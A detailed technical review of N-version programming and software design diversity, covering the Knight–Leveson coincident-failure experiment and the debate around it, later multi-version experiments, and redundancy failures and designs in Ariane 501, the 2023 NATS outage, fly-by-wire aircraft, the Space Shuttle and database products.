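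Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code was different. But the first program also failed on all 37 inputs where this fault made the second fail.

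Programs could also fail together because of faults that had little in common. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code. Some correlated failures came from equivalent logical errors, but others came from apparently different ones. They attributed this to special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson recall being puzzled that some of these faults were in completely unrelated parts of the programs. They concluded that the connection was in the steps the programs took to compute an answer for a given input, not in the faulty lines themselves.

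Suppose three radar points lie exactly on a line. One program tries to find a circle through them using a formula that divides by the area of the triangle they form. The area is zero, so the program crashes. Another program handles circles correctly but doesn't handle 180-degree angles. The two faults look unrelated, but the same three points trigger both.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study by Knight and Paul Ammann that shows what such special cases look like. For some of the faults in these programs, they varied two radar coordinates, kept all other inputs fixed, and marked where the program failed. In the examples they show, the failures form solid patches in which every input they tried gave a wrong answer. The patches vary so much in size that they could map one with points 0.2 units apart but needed a spacing of 0.000001 for another.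 Two programs will fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if their faults are unrelated. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which analyzed 20 programs from another experiment, also concluded that both conceptually related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures.

These findings fit the difficulty function, which depends only on how many programs fail on an input, not on why they fail. They also mean that a project can't conclude that its versions will fail independently just because they contain different faults.

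### Whether the specification was at fault

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. The earlier experiment had helped them remove ambiguities from it. If a flaw in the specification had made many programs fail together, the remedy would have been a better specification.

Later work gives some reason to qualify that judgment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems and found an ambiguity in two of the 15 conditions. Both conditions require an angle less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is an input value. The glossary allows programmers to measure an angle either clockwise or anticlockwise. An angle of a in one direction is 2π − a in the other, so in exact arithmetic the choice does not affect the result.

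With a six-digit comparison, however, the direction in which the angle is measured can change the result. Suppose that ε is 3 and the angle is 0.141591 radians. The lower limit is 0.141593, so the angle is below it and the condition is true. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.141594 and the upper limit is 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so the function treats them as equal and the condition is false. A program could therefore follow the specification and still disagree with the reference.

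The ambiguity matters only in borderline cases, and the 1986 paper doesn't indicate how many failures, if any, it might have caused. The ambiguity also doesn't explain the forgotten 180-degree case or the wrong array index. Even if it caused some of the shared failures, the test of independence is valid, because versions written from one specification share its flaws in real use too. But the explanation for those failures would be different. Careful editing of the specification could remove them, while it can't do much about failures that occur because programmers find the same geometry difficult.

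### What the authors concluded

Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for the particular problem they studied. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs and asked for more experiments. They also wrote that their result did not mean N-version programming doesn't work or that nobody should use it. An N-version system might be less reliable than the independence formula predicts but still reach its reliability target with more versions, if its designers used Eckhardt and Lee's model to calculate how many it needed.

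Majority voting reduced the average failure rate across all 2,925 possible trios of the 27 programs. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the average rates as 0.000698 for a single program and 0.0000367 for a trio, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed at a rate of about 0.0000011, an improvement of roughly 640-fold. An engineer who relied on the independence formula would therefore have expected a failure rate more than 30 times too low.

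The 19-fold figure also depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable versions one by one, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the improvement from voting each time. The worst program alone accounted for about half of all the failures, and most of these were easy to outvote because no other program shared them. Without it, the improvement fell to 11-fold, and without the worst four programs it was 7-fold. As they removed more, however, it rose, reaching 59-fold after ten removals. When they removed the best programs instead, the improvement mostly shrank.

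Knight and Leveson recommended holding off on N-version programming, until there was more evidence, in systems where failure could cost lives and the safety calculation had assumed independence. They later pointed out that American aviation rules, in practice, allow a critical system no more than about one failure in a billion hours of flight (about 114,000 years), and that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar view in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

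### The dispute with Avižienis

The results challenged a method that Avižienis had spent years developing. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, published a series of objections. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in their reply.

The broadest objection was that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Avižienis wrote that it had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", not the rigorous method his group had developed. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definition in his own earlier papers, in which N people independently write N versions. They had let the students choose how to work, but this did not mean the students had no method. Their rules on communication were the same as those at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with the additional safeguard that some of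 the programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other.

The critics had also run their own experiment at UCLA, in which six two-person teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Testing after acceptance revealed five more, again with one identical pair. Avižienis and Lyu presented this as a different result from the 1986 one, but they were counting identical faults, and the question was how often programs failed on the same input. Fault counts predict failures poorly even for a single program. In the launch interceptor experiment, version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three faults and failed 9,656 times. As Knight and Leveson point out, the UCLA group published no failure rates for its six programs and did not test whether the programs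 failed independently.

They also doubted that the stricter method made programs more diverse. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so that the versions could compare their progress as they ran. Programmers who follow the same detailed instructions may make fewer mistakes, but their programs will also have more in common. A stricter process might reduce coincident failures, but to show this, someone would have to develop the same application under both processes and compare the failures. Nobody had done so at the time of the reply.

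Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for a life-critical system, but said that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases were only for screening out unsuitable programs. They described the million inputs as simulated use, not as testing. They also argued that their programs were good by the standards of the field. An earlier set from UCLA had an average failure rate of 0.27, although its 100 test cases may have been unusually hard.

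This objection still has some force. The cosine fault caused as few as 71 failures in a million inputs, so a developer would need about 42,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A project that ran that many tests would have removed some of the shared faults. But more testing reduces dependence only if it removes shared faults at least as effectively as unique ones, which is doubtful. The people who design the tests may overlook the same special cases as the programmers. In a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson had earlier suggested that ordinary slips are easier to catch, so the faults left after testing are more likely to be shared.

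The complaints about voting are the easiest to settle. The experiment used all 241 conditions, and Avižienis and Lyu were wrong to claim that it had reduced them to a single true-or-false value. A more reasonable complaint was that a version counted as failing if even one value was wrong. Suppose one version is wrong only about the first value, another is wrong only about the second, and a third is completely right. The experiment would count this as a majority failure, but voting on each value separately would get everything right, because at least two of the three versions are correct about each value. This could have made voting look worse than it was, but Knight and Leveson report that repeating the vote value by value gave identical results.

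Joseph also argued that a system produces a wrong result only when its versions make similar errors, so a majority of dissimilar failures shouldn't count. But each of the 241 values is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same value must give the same answer. The value-by-value vote already allows for errors that affect different values.

The remaining objections concern the size of the problem and the use of students. Avižienis and Lyu pointed out that the specification was six pages long and that a program of 327 lines could meet it, while the UCLA programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both were small, since software engineers would call a program of 50,000 to 100,000 lines medium-sized. This is a fair reply to the comparison with UCLA, but the experiment was still small. Many faults in big systems occur where components connect, and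 a 500-line procedure has few such connections. The tenfold excess was measured on one geometry problem, so it can't serve as an estimate for a flight-control system. Knight and Leveson had accepted this limit from the start, although they argued that projects would probably duplicate only their most critical functions, which may be small.

The UCLA programmers were also students. They worked in pairs, on a salary, during a summer without classes, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason why these differences should make their mistakes less alike. Professionals might well make fewer mistakes. Shape of Code suggests that using students raised the error rate in 1986, since later studies found much lower rates. But a lower error rate does not imply less dependence, and professionals with similar training might make more uniform mistakes than students. The experiment offers only one anecdote on this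 point, in which a participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, yet the failures of that participant's program were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

None of these objections undermines the rejection of independence for the 27 programs. Avižienis also objected to the word "experiment", because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that they had published both the procedure and the specification, and that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, had since rejected independence for 20 other programs.

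## Later experiments and large collections of human-written programs

Knight and Leveson had tested a single geometry problem, so they couldn't tell how strongly programs for other tasks would fail together. The 20 programs they mentioned in their reply came from a larger experiment with a more realistic task.

### Twenty programs for an aircraft's sensors

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four American universities. Each team wrote a program for an instrument that measures an aircraft's acceleration with eight sensors mounted on the four sloping faces of a pyramid. The program had to identify the faulty sensors and estimate the acceleration from the others. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) analysed the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Their colleagues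 included Lee, Eckhardt's co-author on the theory of the difficulty function, as well as Knight and his critic Kelly.

The teams had ten weeks and worked in Pascal. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, the first specification contained mistakes, and the teams sent in an average of about 150 questions each. The programs went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, then the researchers ran them on 920,746 more inputs.

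The inputs fell into six groups, depending on how many sensors had failed beforehand and whether another failed during the run. Littlewood and colleagues give the average failure rates for single programs and for all possible trios deciding by majority vote. The last column below is the triplication formula applied to the single-program rate.

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, three-way vote | Measured gain | Gain under independence |
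|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1-fold | 8,800-fold |
| None | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3-fold | 4,600-fold |
| Two | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9-fold | 4,000-fold |
| None | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4-fold | 710-fold |
| One | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64-fold | 52-fold |
| Two | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12-fold | 12-fold |

In the four groups where the programs were most reliable, voting reduced the failure rate only two- to fivefold. In the other two, the gain appears as large as independence predicts when the prediction uses only the average failure rate. That calculation understates the predicted gain because two of the 20 programs caused more than nine-tenths of all the failures, and using the average in effect allows a trio to contain the same bad program more than once. Real trios contain three different programs, and accounting for this roughly doubles the predicted gain in those two groups.

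Individual trios also varied widely around the average. Bishop reports that 60 to 80 per cent of them, depending on the group of inputs, masked every failure, while about one in ten reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less. A project that builds one system has only one trio and may not know how effective it is.

*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* traced the failures to particular mistakes. To find a faulty sensor, the programs made six comparisons, checking each face of the pyramid against every other face. One bad face normally made the three comparisons involving it fail. On some inputs, a comparison between two good faces also failed, making four. Five of the 20 teams handled this case wrongly, in different ways. Two treated four failed comparisons like five or six, while another added up the failures for each face and did not allow for a total of eight.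 This oversight made all five programs fail together on 47 inputs.

The five teams came from three universities, and *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* concluded that working at separate sites did little to prevent related mistakes. It also identified testing as a possible source of dependence between the versions. A fault that survives testing must affect inputs that the tests missed, so if the versions go through similar tests, their surviving faults are more likely to affect the same inputs.

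### Failures that coincide because of the task

Bishop describes another reason the amount of dependence varies from task to task. Many programs calculate several conditions and combine them with "or", so the output is true if at least one condition is true. A mistake in one condition therefore changes the output only when all the other conditions are false.

Suppose that two programs each get a condition wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, and that this mistake changes the output only when the other conditions are all false, which happens on 5 per cent of inputs. Each program then produces a wrong output on 0.05 per cent of inputs. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or five in a million. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in four million, which is 20 times too low because the mistakes, though independent, can affect the output only on the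 same 5 per cent of inputs.

The launch interceptor problem contains many such "or" steps. Bishop calculated that they could raise the rate of coincident failure by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggested that the 1986 experiment might be close to a worst case in this respect. This is a better objection than most of those Avižienis and his students raised, because it would explain a tenfold excess without assuming that programmers think alike. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Knight and Leveson found the same mistakes in several programs. The NASA trios also gained very little, even though the NASA task is mostly arithmetic and has little that could mask errors in this way.

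Dependence between failures can also make a system more reliable. In an experiment on a nuclear reactor's protection system, Bishop's group switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In some of the pairs that coincided less often, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0. Only one of those answers is wrong for any given input, so the two programs could never fail together.

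### The same task in Hong Kong

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports much better results on the NASA task. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong spent twelve weeks writing the program in C. They had the corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests. The researchers then ran all 34 programs on 100,000 random inputs.

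Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, which gives an average failure rate of 0.0014 across all 34. On 57 inputs, two programs failed together, and no input caused more than two to fail.

Cai and colleagues present this as evidence for N-version programming, but they did not compare the 57 coincident failures with the number that independence predicts. Given how often each of the four programs failed, the prediction is about 63. The close agreement is partly luck, because the individual pairs behaved quite differently:

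| Pair of programs | Coincident failures expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Programs 22 and 34 both failed mainly when a sensor broke during the run. Calculating the expected number of joint failures separately for each group of inputs and adding the results gives 24, almost exactly the number observed. The two programs failed together more often than their overall failure rates suggest because the same groups of inputs were hard for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Program 29 failed only on a set of exceptional inputs where program 22 rarely failed, and the two never failed together.

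Cai and colleagues credit their better results to a stable specification, a cleaner procedure and better-trained programmers. All of these may have helped, but the design can't separate their effects, and the two experiments also differed in team size, programming language, country and date. The evidence about dependence is also thin. Program 34 took part in every coincident failure, and without it there would have been none. It was so badly written that it contained an intermediate result typed in by hand for one test case. Only three programs failed more than twice, so we can't say much about how another 34 programs would behave.

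The paper also overstates the benefit of voting, reporting a 900- to 20,000-fold improvement in reliability for three versions. To extend the calculation from two versions to three, Cai and colleagues divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, which counts each pair of programs in only one trio when it belongs to 32. After correction, the average trio is about 450 times as reliable as the average program, still a far larger improvement than in the NASA experiment.

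### Programs from an online contest

Experiments with 20 or 30 programs give only a rough picture of how difficulty varies between inputs. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) used programs from the UVa Online Judge, a website that automatically judges programs people worldwide submit for set problems. They studied 36,123 programs for one problem in detail and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

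In the problem they examined most closely, a program builds a sequence from a whole number by halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and repeating this until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, the program has to report the length of the longest sequence for any starting number between them. About a third of the first attempts that the researchers classified went wrong when the first of the two numbers was the larger. The specification didn't rule this out, but many people assumed that it wouldn't happen.

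*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, explains how the researchers formed pairs. They used only each person's first attempt, so that feedback from the website would not affect the result. They ran these programs on the same 2,500 inputs and recorded what share failed on each input. This share directly measures the difficulty function θ(x), and averaging its square gives the failure rate of a randomly chosen 1-out-of-2 system. To imitate better development, they removed the least reliable programs from the pool, a few at a time, and repeated the calculation.

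Averaged over the 60 problems, the gain from using a pair instead of a single program was as follows.

| Average failure rate of the programs | Measured gain | Gain under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 19-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 68-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 135-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As the programs improved, the gain levelled off at around 100-fold, while the gain that independence predicts kept rising.

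A hundredfold gain means that when one program fails, a second fails on the same input about one time in 100. This figure can stay the same as programs improve. Suppose that all the remaining failures come from one mistake, which one programmer in 100 makes and which always affects the same inputs. The gain from pairing is then 100-fold whether the mistake affects a thousandth of inputs or a millionth, because the failure rates of the single program and the pair fall in the same proportion.

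The earlier experiments measured gains for trios. Each trio contains three pairs, so it fails roughly three times as often as a 1-out-of-2 system. A hundredfold gain for a pair therefore corresponds to about a 33-fold gain for a trio, not far from the 19-fold gain in the launch interceptor experiment.

But the gain varied widely between problems, especially among the more reliable pools. In one problem, programs had to find the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. The most reliable of the wrong programs all failed on the same input, 9,375, so a pair of them is no better than one. Van der Meulen found that for problems like this, where a single fault comes to dominate, the gain shrank as the pool became more reliable.

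The collection also provided a test of forced diversity, since people had written the programs in C, C++ or Pascal. Across the 60 problems, pairing C with Pascal improved the gain by only 13 per cent compared with pairing programs at random. Pairing C++ with Pascal improved it by 7 per cent, and pairing C with C++ by 2 per cent. There was good reason to expect a benefit, because programmers working in C and C++ often set the limits of a loop wrongly, while those who used Pascal's standard loop hardly ever did. But the three languages are fairly similar, and most mistakes, such as assuming that the smaller number comes first, have nothing to do with the language.

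In an earlier study, *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (2005), van der Meulen and Revilla found that the best C and Pascal programs for one of three problems failed on different inputs. Mixed pairs of these programs were even more reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. But few Pascal programs remained in the pool at that point, and the researchers did not consider the evidence conclusive.

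People of very different abilities wrote these small programs without supervision, and some may have copied from others. Van der Meulen compares the programs to single modules that a programmer has finished but nobody has checked. The hundredfold figure may not apply to a large system after professional testing. The shape of the result is more convincing than the figure, because it appears across many problems and follows from the theory.

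### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, argued that it is usually better to spend a fixed budget on three ordinary versions of a program than on a single version, even though the three don't fail independently.

If an ordinary program fails once in 1,000 uses, three such programs voting together would fail once in 19,000, assuming the 19-fold gain from the launch interceptor experiment. Hatton thought that even the best development methods of the time could not improve a single program that much. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rose, because better versions would gain more from voting.

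Littlewood and colleagues replied that this last assumption might be wrong. In the launch interceptor data, the gain tended to rise as they removed the worst programs, but in the NASA data it was lowest where the programs were most reliable. If voting brings only a fourfold gain, a single program needs to be only four times better than the ordinary ones to match it, which is much easier to believe. Their preliminary model allowed the dependence to increase or decrease, and they saw no way to predict which would happen on a given project.

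They admitted that neither experiment had been designed to answer the question. This is a weakness of the NASA comparison, which shows the same programs on easier and harder inputs, whereas Hatton's argument is about better and worse programs. The online contest provides a closer test. On average, the gain there grew as the pool of programs improved, but much more slowly than it would have if the programs had failed independently, and for some problems it fell. Hatton may well be right about many projects, but his rule isn't safe to apply without measuring. None of these experiments measured how reliable a single program becomes when one team has three times the budget, which is the other half of the comparison.

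### How long a test would take

No feasible amount of testing could show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to 114 years. But testers would need to wait for about three failures, or 342 years, to distinguish this system from one ten times worse with a small risk of error either way.

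Testers could get around this if they knew that the programs failed independently. Suppose three programs run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. Testers can measure that rate, since a million runs take less than twelve days. If the programs fail independently, the probability that a majority fails on a given run is about 3 × (one in a million)², or three in a trillion. Over an hour of 3,600 runs, the probability is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the same measurements are compatible with an hourly probability anywhere from zero to roughly one in 100.

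Testing the programs together can miss correlated failures, even over a very long period. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. In a century of continuous testing, about 876,000 hours, there is a 92 per cent chance of seeing no coincident failure. Someone who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of three in ten billion per hour, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

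Experiments can therefore refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, as Knight and Leveson did, but they can't confirm it for programs that almost never fail. A more sophisticated model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have to predict coincident failures from measurable quantities, and checking those predictions at very low failure rates would take just as long.

Engineers can instead assume a cautious fixed improvement from redundancy. Van der Meulen and Revilla note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows a tenfold improvement for redundancy. The average pair in the online contest did considerably better, but the average NASA trio improved less than fivefold in four of the six groups of inputs. Redundancy improved average reliability in all of these collections, though usually by much less than it would if failures were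 independent. The amount depended so heavily on the problem that a figure from one task is a poor guide to another.

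## Redundant systems in service: identical and diverse

Engineers who build rockets, airliners and air traffic systems have to decide whether the backup should be a copy of the main system or a different design. Many choose a copy because it is cheaper and protects well against broken parts. Two public inquiries traced how such a backup can fail along with the main system.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after the engine start sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the board of inquiry's findings. The rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. Both ran during the flight, and the main computer was designed to switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

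Each unit was still running a function for aligning its instruments on the launch pad, which had no use after lift-off. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded that limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down. The active unit reached the same conversion about 0.05 seconds later and shut down too, which left the main computer with nothing to switch to. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

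The second unit would have saved the flight if a part had broken in the first. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception, which makes sense if the likely cause is a broken part and a healthy unit is waiting. Lions blamed the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures. Both units had healthy hardware and were doing the same calculation on the same movement.

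The software's clean record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it would work on Ariane 5, because Ariane 4's trajectory could not produce a value large enough to cause the overflow. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Full simulations of the flight might have exposed the mistake, but they used software models in place of the real units.

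A separately written backup might have survived if its programmers had protected that conversion. But a second team working from the same specification would also have lacked Ariane 5's trajectory data, which the project partners had agreed to leave out, and would also have been told to make the system shut down after an exception. The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing with real equipment and realistic trajectories, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates. ESA stressed in *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) that these recommendations did not call the system's architecture into question.

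### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, the system that the company NATS runs to process flight plans for UK airspace stopped working. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator.

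Airlines send their flight plans to Eurocontrol, a European agency, which adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and forwards the plans to NATS. The NATS software works out where each flight will enter and leave UK airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the entry point and looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

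The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system normally handled around 800 in a busy hour. The plan that triggered the error also stayed at the front of the queue, so the system stopped again every time engineers reconnected it. They needed about four hours, and help from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to find the cause.

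The two systems were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, so a power cut or a damaged cable could have stopped one and left the other running. But they had the same hardware and software, and NATS and the manufacturer told the review panel that the backup was mainly for hardware and connection failures. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without receiving one with this combination of waypoints.

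A separately written backup would have been more likely to help here than on Ariane 5. The NATS specification required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the necessary logic, which another team might have included. A simpler remedy would have been to avoid giving the backup the plan that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving it. NATS still defended the shutdown as the safest response, since the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel heard of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure.

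NATS uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the cost of developing, integrating and checking it was the main obstacle to using it more widely. The panel recommended a review of this policy. The regulator, the CAA, judged the recommendation complete in its *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), but did not state there whether NATS had added diverse software anywhere. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) closed the last of the panel's 34 recommendations.

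We can't estimate how often identical backups fail from these two accidents, because there are no public inquiries into cases where a backup works. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007), in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, cite two studies of computers from Tandem, a company that built fault-tolerant machines. One study found that running identical copies protected the system against 131 of 132 software faults, and the other found that it protected against 82 per cent of reported software failures. Many of these faults were elusive and may not recur in a second copy. A study of bug reports for three other programs found that only 5 to 14 per cent of the faults were of this kind, though that may be too low because people are less likely to report a failure they can't reproduce.

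### Airbus, Boeing and the Space Shuttle

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the rudder and other control surfaces. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that such a system must not send wrong commands and must remain available. These requirements conflict if there is only one computer, because shutting it down at the first sign of a fault leaves the pilot without it.

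Airbus deals with this by using self-checking pairs of computers. As Bishop describes the design, one computer monitors another that does the same job with different software, and the pair shuts down if the two disagree by more than a set amount. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. The A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight-control computer, made by different manufacturers with different processors. Each type has one program for giving commands and another for monitoring, for a total of four programs. All four still depend on Airbus's understanding of how the aircraft should behave, so a mistake there could affect them all.

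Comparing different programs is harder than comparing copies, because two correct programs can give slightly different answers. If the permitted difference is too small, healthy computers will shut down, and if it is too large, errors will get through. Decisions between alternatives cause more trouble, as in Bishop's example of a railway junction where stopping either of two trains would be equally safe. Programs that make different choices can all be correct, but voting on each signal separately could produce a combination that none of them chose. Designers can prevent this by making the programs agree at intermediate steps, but this restricts how different the programs can be. Bishop notes that most industrial uses of diverse software have been in applications where the problem hardly arises.

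Boeing varied different things in the 777. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers, each with three channels, or "lanes". All nine lanes calculate the same commands. If one lane in a computer gives a wrong output, the other two exclude it. The three computers also compare their results, and each sends out the middle value, so one wildly wrong command has no effect.

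Bartley calls the lanes identical, but papers by another Boeing engineer, Y. C. Yeh, describe three different processors in each computer, from AMD, Intel and Motorola. Each processor has its own compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, but the source code is the same in every lane. Three teams worked on early prototypes, two of them in languages other than Ada, which the final software uses. Boeing chose a single design for the production aircraft. A common explanation is that the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer really independent. The decision was controversial, and a book review from the University of Bielefeld mentions experts in *Computer Weekly* who thought that Boeing had "defied the principles" of dissimilar redundancy.

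There is some evidence that different compilers make different mistakes. The computer scientist John Regehr and his group generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported about 300 bugs and never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Regehr's explanation is that most of these bugs were deep in the part of a compiler that makes programs run faster, where each compiler represents the program in its own way. The method would miss a mistake that every compiler made, and the group did not test some of the trickier parts of the language. The 777 used Ada compilers, so the result may not carry over exactly. Different compilers also can't protect against a mistake in the source code, because they will all translate it faithfully.

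The 777 has other protection against such a mistake. In its "direct" mode, simpler and mainly analogue electronics control the surfaces without using commands from the primary flight computers. Pilots can also use mechanical controls to move two spoiler panels on the wings and adjust the angle of the horizontal tail. These arrangements vary how the aircraft carries out the task as well as the program that does it.

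The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and re-entry, four of them ran the same software, written by IBM, and compared their outputs. The fifth ran a simpler program written by Rockwell, and the crew could switch to it with a button if the main software failed. The backup protected the Shuttle against a programming mistake in the software that the four main computers shared, but not against a design flaw in the hardware. The two programs also had to meet many of the same mission requirements.

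NASA called off the Space Shuttle's first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main computers. The cause was a timing fault in the main software that had about a one in 67 chance of appearing when the computers started up. The four main computers ran the same program and agreed with each other, so the mismatch was noticed only because the backup ran a different one, though the fault mattered mainly because the two programs had to work together.

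No crew switched to the backup in any of the Shuttle's 135 missions, but this doesn't show that the backup was unnecessary or that it would have worked. Even if the main software had a one in 45 chance of failing on each mission, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 135 missions without a failure. Airbus and Boeing made opposite decisions about writing separate software, but total failures of flight-control computers are too rare for the companies' safety records to show which decision was better.

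In all these designs, the requirements are the hardest thing to vary. Bishop describes a project in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the researchers ran the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Teams that read an ambiguous sentence differently can at least produce different programs, and five of the seven faults affected only one version. But if the requirements are clear but wrong, every team will probably follow them. Bishop therefore suggests that it may be better to introduce diversity at a higher level. For example, Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either system can stop the reactor on its own.

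### Bugs in database products

Commercial software provides more failures to study than aircraft do. Gashi and colleagues collected 181 bug reports for Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and Interbase, four database products that have separate code but accept roughly the same query language, SQL. They ran the commands that triggered each bug on the other products wherever possible.

Twelve of the 181 bugs made two products fail, and none affected more than two. In four of the twelve cases, both products gave the same wrong result without any warning, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the failure. Because 70 of the bugs involved features that only one product had, the better denominator is the 111 that could run on at least two products. About one in nine of those made two products fail. Seven of the twelve shared failures involved the same pair, PostgreSQL and Microsoft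 SQL Server.

A second study used 92 new reports for later releases of PostgreSQL and of Firebird, the open-source successor to Interbase. It found five coincident failures, and again no more than two products failed together. In one, PostgreSQL and Firebird both rejected a valid update that increased every number in a column. The final numbers would all have been different, but both products checked for duplicates after changing each row and found a temporary one. The researchers tried other values, and each time either both products failed or neither did. In another case, both products added two time values incorrectly, but their answers usually differed, so a comparison would normally have caught the mistake.

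Gashi and colleagues also tested whether an older and a newer release of the same product would protect each other.

| Pair | Bugs causing failure in at least one | Bugs causing failure in both |
|---|---|---|
| Interbase 6.0 and its successor, Firebird 1.0 | 84 | 57 |
| PostgreSQL 7.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 93 | 35 |
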